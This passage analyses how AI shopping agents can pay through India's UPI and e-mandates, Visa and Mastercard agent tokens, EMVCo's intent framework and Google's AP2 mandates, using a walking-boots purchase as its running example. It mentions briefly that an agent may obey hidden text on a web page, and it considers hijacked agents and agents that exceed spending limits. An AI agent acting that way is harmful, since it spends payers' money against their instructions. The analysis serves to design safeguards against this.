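Suppose a customer has asked an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops, and at 3 a.m. a shop cuts it to ₹4,000 for two hours. The amount is far below the ₹15,000 limit for recurring payments without an additional factor of authentication (AFA). But she has never used this shop and has no mandate with it, and both registration and the first payment need AFA, so the agent would have to wake her.

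If she already had a mandate with the shop, the notice rule would be the obstacle, because the earliest lawful debit would come 22 hours after the sale ended. The rule restricts only the debit, so a willing shop could accept the order at 3 a.m. at the sale price and charge her the next day. She would wake up to a notice and have most of a day to cancel. This arrangement suits an agent's purchase fairly well, but the shop has to hold the shoes for a customer who might cancel.

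### UPI and its two delegation features

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money instantly between bank accounts through phone apps. The payer normally approves each payment by entering a UPI PIN on their registered phone. UPI is far bigger than any card network in India. *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026) cites NPCI data showing 24.51 billion transactions worth ₹29.82 trillion in August 2026. The average payment was roughly ₹1,200, so even a low limit on agents would leave room for most everyday purchases.

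UPI Reserve Pay lets a payer set money aside for one merchant, which can then take it in parts. According to *UPI Reserve Pay*, a guide for merchants by the Indian payments company Razorpay, the payer blocks a sum in her account with her UPI PIN. Each time the merchant delivers goods or services, it debits the exact price without further authentication, until the money runs out or the block expires. The standard limits are ₹10,000 and 90 days.

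A ₹10,000 block covers four grocery orders of ₹2,400, so the payer enters her PIN about once a month, more often than under an e-mandate. But the grocer can charge her as soon as the agent orders, even if the basket has changed. Like a British variable recurring payment, a Reserve Pay block has limits that the bank enforces. The block also guarantees that the money is available, which Razorpay advertises to merchants as a main benefit.

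According to *NPCI Circulars*, an AI-generated index and so a weaker source than the circulars themselves, a customer can have only one active block per merchant and can revoke it, and the bank must notify the customer of every debit. The index doesn't mention any notice before a debit.

Only some UPI apps support the feature so far. Razorpay names four, including Paytm and NPCI's app, BHIM. Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* lists PhonePe and Google Pay, the two most popular UPI apps, as "coming soon".

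UPI Circle, which NPCI launched in August 2024, lets an account holder (the primary user) share her account with a secondary user, such as a relative. NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024) describes two forms. With partial delegation, the secondary user requests a payment and the primary user completes it with her PIN. With full delegation, the secondary user completes payments alone, up to ₹5,000 each and ₹15,000 a month. BHIM began offering full delegation in November 2025, and Outlook Money reported that a delegation on BHIM can last up to five years.

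On 8 October 2025, NPCI extended UPI Circle to internet-connected devices and software. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, both can be secondary users, which gives AI agents a recognised place in the system for the first time. The same ₹5,000 and ₹15,000 limits apply, and these users can pay only merchants in India, not other people. The analysis also describes a 24-hour cooling period and a requirement that the primary and secondary devices be close together when the payer links them. A household device such as a smart fridge can meet the proximity requirement, but it is unclear how an agent running in a data centre could.

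The table compares the three routes for purchases made while the payer is absent:

| Purchase | E-mandate | UPI Reserve Pay | UPI Circle for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| ₹2,400 of groceries a week from one chosen shop | Yes, with 24 hours' notice | Yes, four orders per PIN entry | Yes, up to six orders a month |
| ₹18,000 flight | No, over ₹15,000 | No, over ₹10,000 | No, over ₹5,000 |
| ₹4,000 shoes in a two-hour sale at a new shop | No, because she has no mandate with the shop | No, because she has reserved no money with the shop | Apparently yes, if she linked the agent earlier |

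Of the three routes, only UPI Circle seems able to support an instruction to buy from "any shop", because she approves a spender, while the other two require her to approve a merchant.

### The pilots

The day after NPCI opened UPI Circle to software, it announced a pilot with Razorpay and OpenAI that lets people in India shop and pay inside ChatGPT. Razorpay says the service uses both UPI Circle and Reserve Pay. Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank are the banking partners, and the online grocer Bigbasket was among the first merchants. Deccan Herald's *NPCI, RazorPay roll out pilot for ChatGPT Agentic AI-powered UPI payments* reported that the partners wanted to see how the service could expand to other kinds of shopping and how UPI could give agents payment credentials that remain under the user's control.

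The pilot began as a private beta, according to PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India*. In a blog post quoted by PYMNTS, Razorpay imagines a user telling an assistant to order her usual groceries, with "no typing a UPI PIN, no entering an OTP". This is more accurate for later orders than for the first, because she must enter her PIN to reserve the money. Razorpay's guide now shows Reserve Pay working in Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT. The partners don't appear to have published how many people have used the pilot or how often an agent bought the wrong thing.

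Cashfree, a rival of Razorpay, launched its own agent payments for merchants on the same day as the pilot, according to Onmanorama (2025). In 2026, Pine Labs released P3P, a protocol that lets agents make UPI payments after one upfront authorisation.

These products work separately, and NPCI wants a common standard. *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle on 1 September, describes a protocol NPCI was preparing for small agent payments without approval for each one. According to Reuters' anonymous sources, as summarised in Apetrei's *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (2026), the protocol would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, and NPCI might change the ₹10,000 and 90-day limits for agents. Users would set rules on when and how much an agent may pay, and the system would verify each agent's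 identity and keep an audit trail. Groceries would probably come first, but NPCI expects agents eventually to respond to discounts or to invest when a price crosses a threshold, an instruction very similar to the one about the walking boots.

NPCI planned to launch the protocol on 10 September 2026 at a conference in Mumbai, but told the industry the night before that the launch would not go ahead. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), citing five people aware of the matter, reported that NPCI was still waiting for the RBI's clearance. NPCI expected to spend a few more months working on user protection, governance and who would be liable when an agent goes wrong, then seek approval again. One of the five said that the existing rules were written for human users and that agents needed enforceable guidelines. No later report suggests that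 the RBI has cleared the protocol.

At the same conference, the chairman of the State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, called for "know your agent" rules covering identity, authentication, consent, transaction limits and revocation (Business Today, *Agentic AI in Banking*, 2026). The UK's FCA announced a similar framework a month later.

### The RBI on agents and on fraud

RBI Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. discussed AI agents in a speech that the RBI published on 7 December 2026. Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) reports that he asked whether a customer who lets an assistant analyse her monthly spending has also authorised it to buy things. He also asked how a bank's monitoring could distinguish a payment the customer wanted from one that an agent made with her genuine credentials but against her wishes. He said banks must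 be able to establish what an agent may do, enforce those limits, and let customers monitor, restrict or revoke the authority. He added that institutions remain responsible for the consequences of tasks they delegate to technology.

He announced no new rule and didn't say who should refund the customer, but his last point suggests that a bank that supports agents shouldn't expect to blame the software.

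The RBI is considering agent payments while it is more concerned about fraud than about slow payments. Reported fraud rose from 260,000 cases worth ₹5.5 billion in 2021 to about 2.8 million cases worth ₹229 billion in 2025, according to official figures cited by Khaitan & Co. In an April 2026 discussion paper, the RBI observed that fraudsters typically manipulate the user and may not break into any system. It proposed a one-hour delay on payments to new recipients, approval by a "trusted person" for customers aged 70 and over, and a "kill switch" that would let customers block all their outgoing digital payments at once.

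In November, Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reported that the RBI had kept the trusted-person idea but dropped the mandatory wait. If the wait had applied to shops, it would have taken up half of the two-hour sale. A kill switch would help a payer whose agent kept buying things, but it would also stop her rent payment. The trusted-person proposal would involve a second person in some payments, while NPCI's protocol would let others go through with no human involved. The two can coexist if the proposal covers large transfers and the protocol covers groceries, but the RBI will have to define the boundary.

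### Does reserving money honour the AFA rule?

NPCI's *Brand Guideline* promotes Reserve Pay partly because it "removes the hassle of multiple OTPs" (one-time passwords). The feature is therefore meant to make the payer go through AFA less often. Whether this defeats the AFA rule depends on what counts as the payment.

On the favourable reading, the reservation counts as the payment that needs AFA. The payer uses two factors, her phone and her PIN, and she knows the merchant, the maximum and the expiry date. The later debits only settle what she approved, much as EU law lets a hotel take its final bill from a sum the guest agreed to block on her card. If the agent malfunctions, she can't lose more through the block than the ₹10,000 she reserved.

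The wording of the directions suggests instead that each debit needs two factors. They require two factors for "all digital payment transactions", and each debit pays for a different purchase on a different day. Unlike a hotel guest, who knows that she is paying for a room, a payer who reserves ₹10,000 with a large marketplace doesn't know whether her agent will spend it on rice or headphones, or which seller will supply them.

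Reserve Pay and UPI Circle are also missing from the RBI's list of exemptions. The list does include e-mandates, and Pine Labs calls the Reserve Pay block a mandate. But if Reserve Pay counted as an e-mandate, each debit would require 24 hours' notice, a rule from which the RBI has exempted only toll tags and transit cards. The instant debits that make Reserve Pay useful to an agent would break that rule. Reserve Pay is therefore allowed only if the RBI permits it separately or if its debits are not treated as payments in their own right.

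The RBI apparently doesn't consider delegation unlawful in itself, since its governor launched UPI Circle and the banks it supervises offer Reserve Pay. The legal doubt matters mainly when something goes wrong, for example if a hijacked agent spends ₹9,600 of a payer's reserved money on goods for a criminal. If the debits needed AFA and didn't have it, her bank owes her the full amount. If the PIN she entered weeks earlier was enough, the bank can argue that she authorised the spending, and she may have to rely on the ordinary rules for unauthorised payments. A separate RBI proposal, which Khaitan & Co describes, would compensate victims of small digital frauds up to ₹25,000 and split the cost between the customer, the two banks and an industry fund. The proposal would help if an agent were hijacked, but probably not if it ordered the wrong groceries by mistake.

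When the payer has chosen the grocer herself, Reserve Pay seems to preserve most of the protection AFA is meant to provide. A thief can't create the reservation without her phone and PIN, and she has decided who gets the money and the maximum amount. However, she can't stop an individual purchase in advance, as she could under the e-mandate rules.

UPI Circle with full delegation preserves much less. The payer authenticates the link to her agent, which then chooses the shop, amount and time of each payment. BHIM allows a human delegate five years, over which the limit of ₹15,000 a month adds up to ₹900,000. If NPCI allowed software the same period, a single authentication could cover all of that spending, and the monthly limit would protect the payer far more than the authentication did.

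The RBI could easily remove the doubt, because its list of exemptions allows for later additions. It could exempt agent payments on conditions such as a low limit, an immediate notice of each debit and a named party that bears the loss when the agent exceeds its instructions.

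## Visa, Mastercard and EMVCo: card tokens issued to agents

India's UPI Circle lets an account holder approve software as a spender with its own limits. Visa and Mastercard are building something similar for cards. Their rules bind banks and shops in most countries, so their systems could reach payers well before new laws do. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay each give an agent a token in place of the card number. They also authenticate the cardholder, usually with a passkey, and record what she asked the agent to buy. The technology seems able to complete a purchase without her present, but in the two live European purchases the companies have described in most detail, the shopper confirmed the purchase before the payment went through.

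### Enrolling a card with an agent

Before an agent can pay, its operator must register with the network. For Visa, the operator must get permission to request tokens and must enter its agent in a registry. The agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key, and Visa checks the signature whenever the agent asks for card details. A small developer can connect through a larger firm that has permission to request tokens.

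The payer then enrols her card. Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide*, from a payments company that Visa owns, covers the pilot version of late 2025, in which enrolment works roughly like this:

1. The agent submits the card, and Cybersource creates a token that stays inactive until the payer has proved her identity.
2. The issuer decides whether to trust this combination of card and device. It can approve at once or challenge her, for example with a code by text message or a prompt in her banking app.
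3. She creates a passkey on her phone. After that she can authenticate with her fingerprint, as long as she uses the same phone and card.

*Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, documentation from Basis Theory, a company that connects agents to both networks, shows the steps a payer sees on screen. With Visa, she chooses how to verify her identity, enters a code, creates a passkey and approves the purchase. With Mastercard, she completes equivalent steps on a page that Mastercard hosts.

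Visa says the resulting token works only for that agent, and only for purchases on the user's behalf. A thief who copied it from a shop's database couldn't use it through another app.

According to Cybersource, one advantage is that later purchases avoid repeated calls to the issuer. The issuer may therefore challenge the payer directly only once, at enrolment, and then rely on the network's passkey. It keeps its legal duty, though. Hans Overeem, head of payments at ING in the Netherlands, explained in an interview by Macovei (2026), *Europe's live agentic payment*, that the bank remains responsible for authenticating the customer.

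### Recording the instruction and its limits

Once the payer has enrolled her card, she can tell the agent what to buy, and the agent passes the instruction on as a mandate. In Cybersource's version, each mandate must contain a description of the purchase, an expiry time and an amount above which the payment should fail. The shop's name and the quantity are optional.

The agent must also report how and when the payer authenticated, and must report this again if it changes or cancels the mandate. This should stop it from raising its own limit without the payer's knowledge. However, the guide treats the passkey's signed response as optional when an agent sets or changes a mandate. Without that response, Visa would have only the operator's claim that the payer had authenticated.

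Visa says it then makes two comparisons. When the agent has found the goods, it requests card credentials for a specific shop and amount, and Visa compares this request with the instruction. When the shop's payment request arrives through the acquirer, Visa compares it with the agent's request. An agent with permission to spend €120 therefore shouldn't be able to obtain credentials for €500, and a shop that quoted €112 shouldn't be able to charge €150.

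The agent and the acquirer may identify the same shop differently. A website called Alpine Boots might belong to a company that the acquirer knows as AB Retail GmbH. Visa acknowledges that the system needs a way to link the two identities. Without that link, Visa could block a genuine purchase or miss a payment to the wrong company.

Visa can check the goods only if the agent describes them. In Cybersource's guide, a request for credentials must include the amount, the currency and the shop's name, country and web address. Details such as the product's name, quantity and colour are optional. Visa can therefore enforce a price limit much more reliably than a requirement about the product itself, such as boot size.

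### How a shop recognises a genuine agent

Many shops block automated visitors because bots scrape prices, hoard stock and test stolen cards. A genuine shopping agent looks much like these bots. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how shops can use the protocol to tell the two apart.

The operator holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The agent uses the private key to sign chosen parts of each web request, such as the address of the page and the time. The shop's server assembles the same parts into text called the signature base and uses the public key to check the signature against it. The check fails if somebody altered one of those parts on the way or signed with a different key.

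The shop also needs to know that the key belongs to an approved agent. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that the shop, or the content delivery network that handles its web traffic, checks signatures against Visa's registry. Because the delivery network can check the signatures, a shop may not have to rebuild its checkout. Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that the messages can also carry payment data and that the initial specifications apply only to Visa's network.

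A valid signature shows that a registered agent sent the request, but not that the agent understood its user. An agent that has obeyed hidden text on a web page still signs correctly. Birch welcomes the networks' registries but points out that they don't by themselves give a shop portable, legally recognised proof of what the agent's user authorised. He sees this as an identity problem that payment firms can't solve alone.

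### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard's design is similar. Fourez (2025) explains in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* that Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they can pay with its "agentic tokens". Shops recognise the agents through Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard that uses the same signing method as Visa's protocol. The agent then completes the shop's ordinary payment form, using a changing code that Mastercard formats to fit the standard card fields.

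Shops that connect more closely to agents can receive data on the consumer's intent, including the basket, the spending limit, the period of validity and whether the agent acted alone. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, suggests that shops could use this data as evidence if a cardholder disputes a payment.

Mastercard added Verifiable Intent in March 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, the standard links the consumer's identity, her instructions and the outcome in one tamper-resistant record. Mastercard developed it with Google, whose AP2 mandates serve a similar purpose.

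According to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*, if the consumer is present, the record confirms that she approved the basket. If the agent is acting more independently, the shop receives enough information to judge whether to ask her for another confirmation. The shop has a reason not to ask, because it could lose the sale if she is asleep and doesn't respond.

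### The walking boots under Visa's scheme

The payer's instruction fits Cybersource's mandate fields well. The limit is €120, the mandate expires after 30 days, the shop name field is left empty, and the description reads "walking boots, size 42". The table traces the purchase as far as Visa's and Cybersource's documents allow, assuming nobody wakes her on day 19.

| Step | What the payer sees | What the issuer sees | What cryptography fixes |
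|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: she enrols her card | A code or banking prompt, then a request to create a passkey | A request to trust her card and phone | The passkey works only with that phone and card |
| Day 1: she gives the instruction | Her instruction and a fingerprint prompt | Probably nothing | Her passkey responded at that time |
| Day 19: the agent visits the shop | Nothing | Nothing | A registered agent sent the request, and nobody altered the signed parts |
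| Day 19: the agent asks Visa for credentials | Nothing | Probably nothing | The agent signed the request, and Visa returned a code for use with her token |
| Day 19: the shop requests payment | Perhaps an alert from her bank | €112, the shop's name, the token and the code | The code is genuine for that token |
| Day 19: the agent reports the result | A confirmation when she wakes | Nothing new | Cybersource signs a record of the completed purchase |

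The boot size is missing from the last column. When the agent's operator requests a passkey check, Cybersource requires an amount and a merchant's name and web address, but no description of the goods, which the agent sends separately. On day 1 there is no shop yet, so the operator could presumably enter only the €120 limit and its own name. If the agent wrote "size 41" by mistake, she couldn't catch the error when she gave her fingerprint unless the app had shown her the text first.

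Visa should refuse to issue the credentials if delivery took the total over €120, or if the agent asked for them on day 31. Unless a fraud check caught it, a fake shop would pass Visa's checks because the mandate doesn't name a shop.

Cybersource's list of required fields does not require the agent to obtain another fingerprint on day 19, so the technology seems able to complete the purchase while the payer sleeps. In the European Union, dynamic linking remains the obstacle, so the purchase would need an exemption.

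Visa's own example avoids this difficulty. A cardholder called Julie asks her agent for new shoes, picks a pair from its suggestions and authenticates with her passkey, and the agent then pays. She knows which shoes she is buying when she authenticates, so this is a human-present purchase in which the agent mainly saves her from filling in a form.

### What people approved in Europe's live purchases

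Santander (2026) and Mastercard announced on 2 March what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. The bank used its real payment systems in a controlled environment with preset limits, and said this was not a commercial rollout. Grant (2026) reported in *Santander and Mastercard Pilot Agentic Commerce* that the agent bought a T-shirt. Santander did not say in its announcement whether the customer saw the T-shirt and its price before the agent paid.

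In a later article, *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce*, Mastercard executive van de Walle (2026) lists Santander among 36 banks and card issuers that had completed agent purchases. He says these purchases used passkeys and took place on Priceless.com, which Mastercard runs. If the T-shirt purchase was one of them, Mastercard supplied both the shop and the payment network, which is an easier test than buying from an unknown shop on the open web.

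Van de Walle also says that every Mastercard issuer in Europe can now support Agent Pay "at a network level". This describes the network's capability, and many of those issuers may not yet offer agent payments to their customers.

The payment processor Worldline (2026) described another Mastercard purchase on 2 June, involving an ING cardholder in the Netherlands. A merchant's AI agent found concert tickets within the shopper's budget for an anniversary present, and completed the purchase only after the shopper explicitly approved it. Worldline said that agents could in future make purchases within preset limits.

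A month later, Worldline (2026) and ING completed a purchase with Visa in Germany that came closer to the boots example. The consumer told a merchant's agent in advance what to buy and when, and the agent identified a product. But the consumer confirmed the transaction with a biometric passkey before ING approved it.

ING also mentioned "delayed capture", in which a shop can collect the money several days after the issuer approves the payment. This suits pre-orders, but it doesn't remove the dynamic linking requirement.

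On the same day, Visa (2026) announced live agent purchases with more than 30 European issuers at independent merchants, including lastminute.com and Frasers. Visa said that every purchase used its passkeys, in support of SCA, and that each payment was linked to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction. It did not say whether each instruction approved the final basket or only gave the agent permission to look for something. Only approval of the final basket would clearly satisfy dynamic linking.

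#### Where authentication takes place

In these deployments, SCA seems to take place at each purchase, in addition to the identity check at enrolment. No company mentioned using an exemption. The announcements therefore show that an agent can find goods and handle the checkout under European rules, but not that it can lawfully pay an unknown shop when its user is unavailable to authenticate.

Worldline promotes delegated authentication, in which a trusted firm carries out SCA on the issuer's behalf, so that the bank doesn't have to check every transaction manually. Xavier Sheikrojan, of the fraud-prevention company Signifyd, warns in *What happens to payments when AI becomes the shopper?* that this requires formal agreements with issuers and a platform that accepts liability. The trusted firm's check must still cover everything the issuer's would.

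For now, most shoppers may want to confirm each purchase. A survey cited in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) found that 56% of consumers would let agents search for and compare products, but only 37% would let them authorise payments.

#### How much outsiders have confirmed

Almost everything known about these purchases comes from the companies that took part. A reporter for Payment Expert's *Why merchants were a missing link for Visa's agentic commerce future* (2026) attended Visa's event in Paris and spoke to its executives, but the article largely repeats what they said. Macovei's interview also features only Worldline, ING and Visa. The most cautious comment in Visa's announcement comes from the chief executive of a merchant, lastminute.com, who described the work as a pilot in its "early days".

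The purchases seem real, since dozens of banks and several merchants have agreed to be named as participants. Outsiders can't judge how well the systems work, because nobody independent appears to have published how many purchases failed, how often an agent chose the wrong product or what the approval screens showed. PaymentsJournal's *ING Completes Europe's First Fully Agentic Transaction* concluded that existing payment systems can support agents, but that questions about trust, security and adoption remain.

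### What a 3DS request can tell the issuer

An issuer that knew an agent was involved in a payment could apply different fraud checks. Worldline says the ING purchase on Mastercard's network carried identifiers that showed the bank an agent was involved. The card industry doesn't yet have a common version of these identifiers. EMVCo, the technical body that the big card networks jointly own, manages the 3-D Secure standard and has said only that it may develop "Agentic Transaction Indicators".

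The existing standard has a request type, called 3DS Requestor Initiated (3RI), for when the cardholder isn't at the checkout. A shop can send a 3RI request to authenticate a later payment without the cardholder, often by referring to an earlier check. Typical uses are subscriptions, instalments and orders that ship in several parcels.

Each 3RI request contains an indicator that gives the reason for it. An agent's purchase on day 19 doesn't match any of the specific reasons, so a shop might choose the catch-all value, "other payment". But the requester fills in this field itself, and the field contains no evidence the issuer could use to verify the claim. "Other payment" therefore doesn't show that an agent placed the order, that the payer instructed it or that she passed SCA. It also doesn't make the purchase a merchant-initiated transaction.

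A 3RI request can still lead to a proper check through decoupled authentication. The issuer contacts the payer separately, for example in her banking app, while the shop waits up to seven days for the answer. If the shop agreed to hold the boots at €112, she could approve the payment over breakfast instead of at 3 a.m. This would satisfy the European rule without a new exemption, but the shop would have to be willing to wait, and it wouldn't work for the last pair in a flash sale.

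### EMVCo's plan to share the payer's intent

EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework for card payments by AI agents on 1 September and invited comments until the end of that month. The draft proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where payment firms could register what a consumer has authorised, look it up and update it before, during and after a payment.

EMVCo wants to complement systems such as Verifiable Intent, which use cryptography to prove what a consumer agreed to. Their signed records don't show whether she has since cancelled the instruction or the agent has already made the purchase. EMVCo's draft therefore concentrates on authority that lasts over time, such as authority to make recurring purchases or spend up to a cumulative budget.

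PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. If the agent has already spent $240, another $70 basket exceeds the limit even though the card credential is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. An issuer could catch this alone if it knew the limit and all the payments used one token. A shared record would help most if the consumer had given the agent cards from two banks, because neither bank would see the total on its own.

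The framework would help less with the boots. The issuer could learn from it that the payer wanted size 42, but would also need reliable product data from the shop to notice that the agent had ordered size 41. Sharing instructions can also reveal sensitive information, such as the purchase of a pregnancy test. EMVCo's draft includes rules for authorised retrieval, and their details will determine who can see which information.

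EMVCo expects the framework to inform later changes to 3DS and to card tokens. It also lists "Know Your Agent" tools, which would identify the agent, as possible further work. Nobody has to adopt this yet. EMVCo does not appear to have published final specifications by early December 2026, so an issuer that wants to see the payer's instruction today depends on what its network or the agent's operator offers.

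### Who pays when the agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose a payer sets a €120 limit for boots, but her agent records it as €150 and buys a pair for €139 while she sleeps. The payment passes every network check because the mandate contains the wrong limit. In the EU, the payment is very likely unauthorised, so her issuer must refund her. The networks' rules then affect whether the issuer can recover the money from the shop or its acquirer.

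Who bears the loss usually depends on authentication. Cybersource says payments with its passkey service are eligible for a liability shift to the issuer, like the one for 3DS. Its sample responses include one with code 05, which Visa uses for authenticated payments, and one with code 07, which is for payments without authentication. The issuer would probably bear the loss if the €139 payment carried 05, but with 07 it could probably charge the payment back, and the shop would lose €139 even though it had sold the right boots at its advertised price.

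According to Cybersource, since April 2024 Visa has used only authorization data, the data in the request for the issuer's approval, to determine fraud dispute rights. This is a general rule with no provision for agents. Unless Visa changes it or adds the stored mandate to those data, even a perfect record of the payer's instruction might not change who can bring a fraud dispute.

A chargeback usually involves the issuer, the acquirer and the shop, but not the agent's operator, even though the operator made the mistake. The operator pays only if it has promised to, for instance in its terms of service or its contract with the network. Neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to have published a dispute category for an agent that exceeded its instructions, or a rule that makes the operator pay.

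If the agent orders size 41, a chargeback is unlikely to succeed because the shop delivered what the agent ordered. EU consumers can usually return online purchases within 14 days, so the mistake might cost her only the postage. That right doesn't cover concert tickets for a fixed date, like those the ING cardholder's agent bought in June. Asking for approval first makes more sense for purchases the buyer can't undo.

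Sheikrojan also expects less clear-cut disputes, in which a customer might admit asking for the goods but deny letting the agent use that card. He adds that a customer may dispute a purchase she wanted if the shop's name is unclear on her statement. His company sells protection against such losses, but both problems seem plausible when the customer never visited the shop.

### What private rules can settle

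Card networks have long filled gaps in payments law. If an agent pays a fake shop that meets all the payer's conditions, the payment may count as authorised under PSD2, leaving the payer with no right to a refund. Under the networks' rules, the payer's card issuer can usually still charge the payment back if the goods never arrive or turn out to be counterfeit.

PSD2 leaves the form of consent to contract, so a card network could require issuers to accept a registered mandate as valid consent. That would answer Ashurst's doubt about whether the issuer had agreed to it. A network could also require operators to cover losses from badly recorded mandates as a condition of joining its registry. That seems fairer than making the shop cover them, and it would give operators a reason to show users the exact mandate before they approve it.

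Network rules can't override the law, however. PSPs can't reduce a consumer's statutory rights by contract unless PSD2 expressly allows it, so a network can decide which firm bears a loss but can't pass it to a payer who is entitled to a refund. A network also can't declare that a fingerprint from day 1 satisfies dynamic linking.

The networks' rules apply only to the firms that join. An agent that types an ordinary card number into a checkout needs no agent token and leaves no mandate with Visa or Mastercard. The purchase may look normal to the issuer. If the payer later complains, the only record of what she asked for may be the agent operator's chat history.

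## Google's AP2 and the OpenAI–Stripe protocol: records of what the buyer approved

An operator's chat history is weak evidence of what a payer asked for, because the operator controls it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed records that the shop and the payment firms can check before any money moves. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, is simpler and limits what the agent's payment token can buy. Neither protocol replaces the issuer, so a European card payment made through either one still needs SCA or an exemption.

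### AP2's records and who signs them

Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025 and released the current version, 0.2, in April 2026. According to *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of the protocol by Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), the first version focused mainly on purchases made with the user present. Version 0.2 added purchases made while the user is absent, and defences against the reuse of old mandates.

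AP2's "Intent Mandate" and "Cart Mandate" of 2025 correspond roughly to the open and closed forms of what is now called the Checkout Mandate. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, and a closed mandate approves one exact purchase. The Payment Mandate, which covers the payment itself, also has both forms.

| Record | What it contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
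| Open Checkout Mandate | The goods and shops the payer would accept | The payer's digital credential or the agent's operator |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on the amount, payee, card and date | The payer's digital credential or the agent's operator |
| Checkout | The exact basket and price | The shop |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Approval of that basket | As above if the payer is present, otherwise the agent |
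| Closed Payment Mandate | Approval of one payment, with its amount, payee and card | As above if the payer is present, otherwise the agent |
| Receipts | Whether the purchase and the payment succeeded | The shop and its payment processor |

The payer approves mandates on a screen that AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a Trusted Surface. The screen is run by ordinary software, with no language model, and could belong to her bank, her digital wallet or the agent's app.

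After the buyer approves, the next step depends on which of two models the operator uses. In the first, an outside firm has already issued her a digital credential, and her approval produces a signature with the credential's key. In the second, she needs no credential, because the operator shows her the terms in its app and signs with its own key. The second is easier to set up, but every shop and payment firm has to decide whether to trust each operator.

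### How the records expose a later change

AP2 uses the same general kind of signature as Visa's protocol for recognising agents. It combines these signatures with a hash, a short code that software calculates from a piece of text. Changing a single character of the text changes the hash.

Suppose the shop signs a checkout for one pair of boots in size 42 at €112. Both closed mandates contain the hash of that checkout. If somebody later changes the price to €115 or the size to 41, the hash of the altered checkout no longer matches the one in the mandates. The hashes also don't match if a thief attaches the Payment Mandate to a different basket. In UCP, Google's wider shopping protocol, the Checkout Mandate must also contain the shop's signature, so neither side can easily deny the terms afterwards.

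These measures let a firm detect a change if it runs the check, but they don't prevent the change. The specification therefore requires the shop to verify the Checkout Mandate and the firm that supplies the card token to verify the Payment Mandate.

### When the payer is present and when she is asleep

When the payer is present, the agent assembles the basket and the shop signs it. The Trusted Surface shows her the signed basket, and she approves both closed mandates, for example with her fingerprint. AP2's specification acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout could often replace this procedure, because she sees and approves the final basket anyway.

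The protocol matters more for the purchase on day 19. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps, which for the boots would be roughly these:

1. On day 1, the agent drafts the two open mandates. The Trusted Surface shows them to the payer, and she authenticates and approves them. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. On day 19, the agent finds the boots, and the shop signs a checkout for €112.
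3. The agent signs the two closed mandates with its own key.
4. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the firm that holds her card details. This firm checks that the payment fits her limits and releases a token.
5. The agent sends the shop the token and the two Checkout Mandates. The shop checks that the basket meets her conditions and takes the payment.

The shop or the credential provider can also refuse to proceed without the buyer. It returns an error that requires her to come back and approve the closed mandates herself, which makes the purchase a human-present one.

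Protection against duplicate orders is weaker. AP2 forbids the agent from signing for a second basket until it has a receipt showing that the first failed, but it allows credential providers and card networks to reject overlapping orders without requiring them to. With a British variable recurring payment, the bank itself would refuse payment for a second pair.

### The walking boots as a mandate

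Using the fields in AP2's documentation, the payer's instruction would look something like this:

| Her words | Field | Value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These walking boots in size 42" | Acceptable items | The product code and title for size 42 | The shop |
| One pair, by implication | Quantity | 1 | The shop |
| "Below €120" | Amount range | No more than €119.99 | The credential provider and card network |
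| "Any shop" | Allowed merchants and allowed payees | Left out | Nobody |
| "In the next 30 days" | Expiry | 30 days after signing | Everyone who receives the mandate |

Writing the instruction this way settles one earlier ambiguity, because the amount range applies to the final payment. Boots priced at €117 with €9 delivery would therefore exceed it.

It also creates a problem, because AP2 has no field for size and the shop matches goods by product code, which will often be its own stock code. A shop the payer has never heard of probably uses a different code for the same boots, so its basket would fail the check. A barcode number shared by all sellers might solve this if shops put it in the product code field. Otherwise the agent has to list the codes of particular shops in advance, or leave out the item condition so that any shop can qualify. If it leaves out the condition, her signed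 mandate no longer mentions size 42.

Small errors in these fields could be expensive. The documentation defines the maximum in cents, but its example shows "100.50", which looks like dollars. If one developer wrote 11999 to mean €119.99 and another read it as whole euros, the payer's limit would become €11,999. The documentation also recommends the shortest workable expiry, and its sample mandate lasts one hour. A 30-day mandate gives anyone who hijacks the agent far longer to misuse it.

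Splitting the instruction between two mandates protects the payer's bargaining position, because the shop receives her conditions about the goods while her price limit goes to the payment firms. A shop that knew she would pay up to €119.99 might not offer the boots for €112. The split protects her less if the shop processes its own payments, which AP2 allows.

### What the signatures prove

If every check succeeds on day 19, the records are good evidence that nobody altered the terms after signing, that the shop offered that basket at €112, and that the agent named in the open mandates accepted that offer. They also show that whoever controlled the first signing key approved the original conditions.

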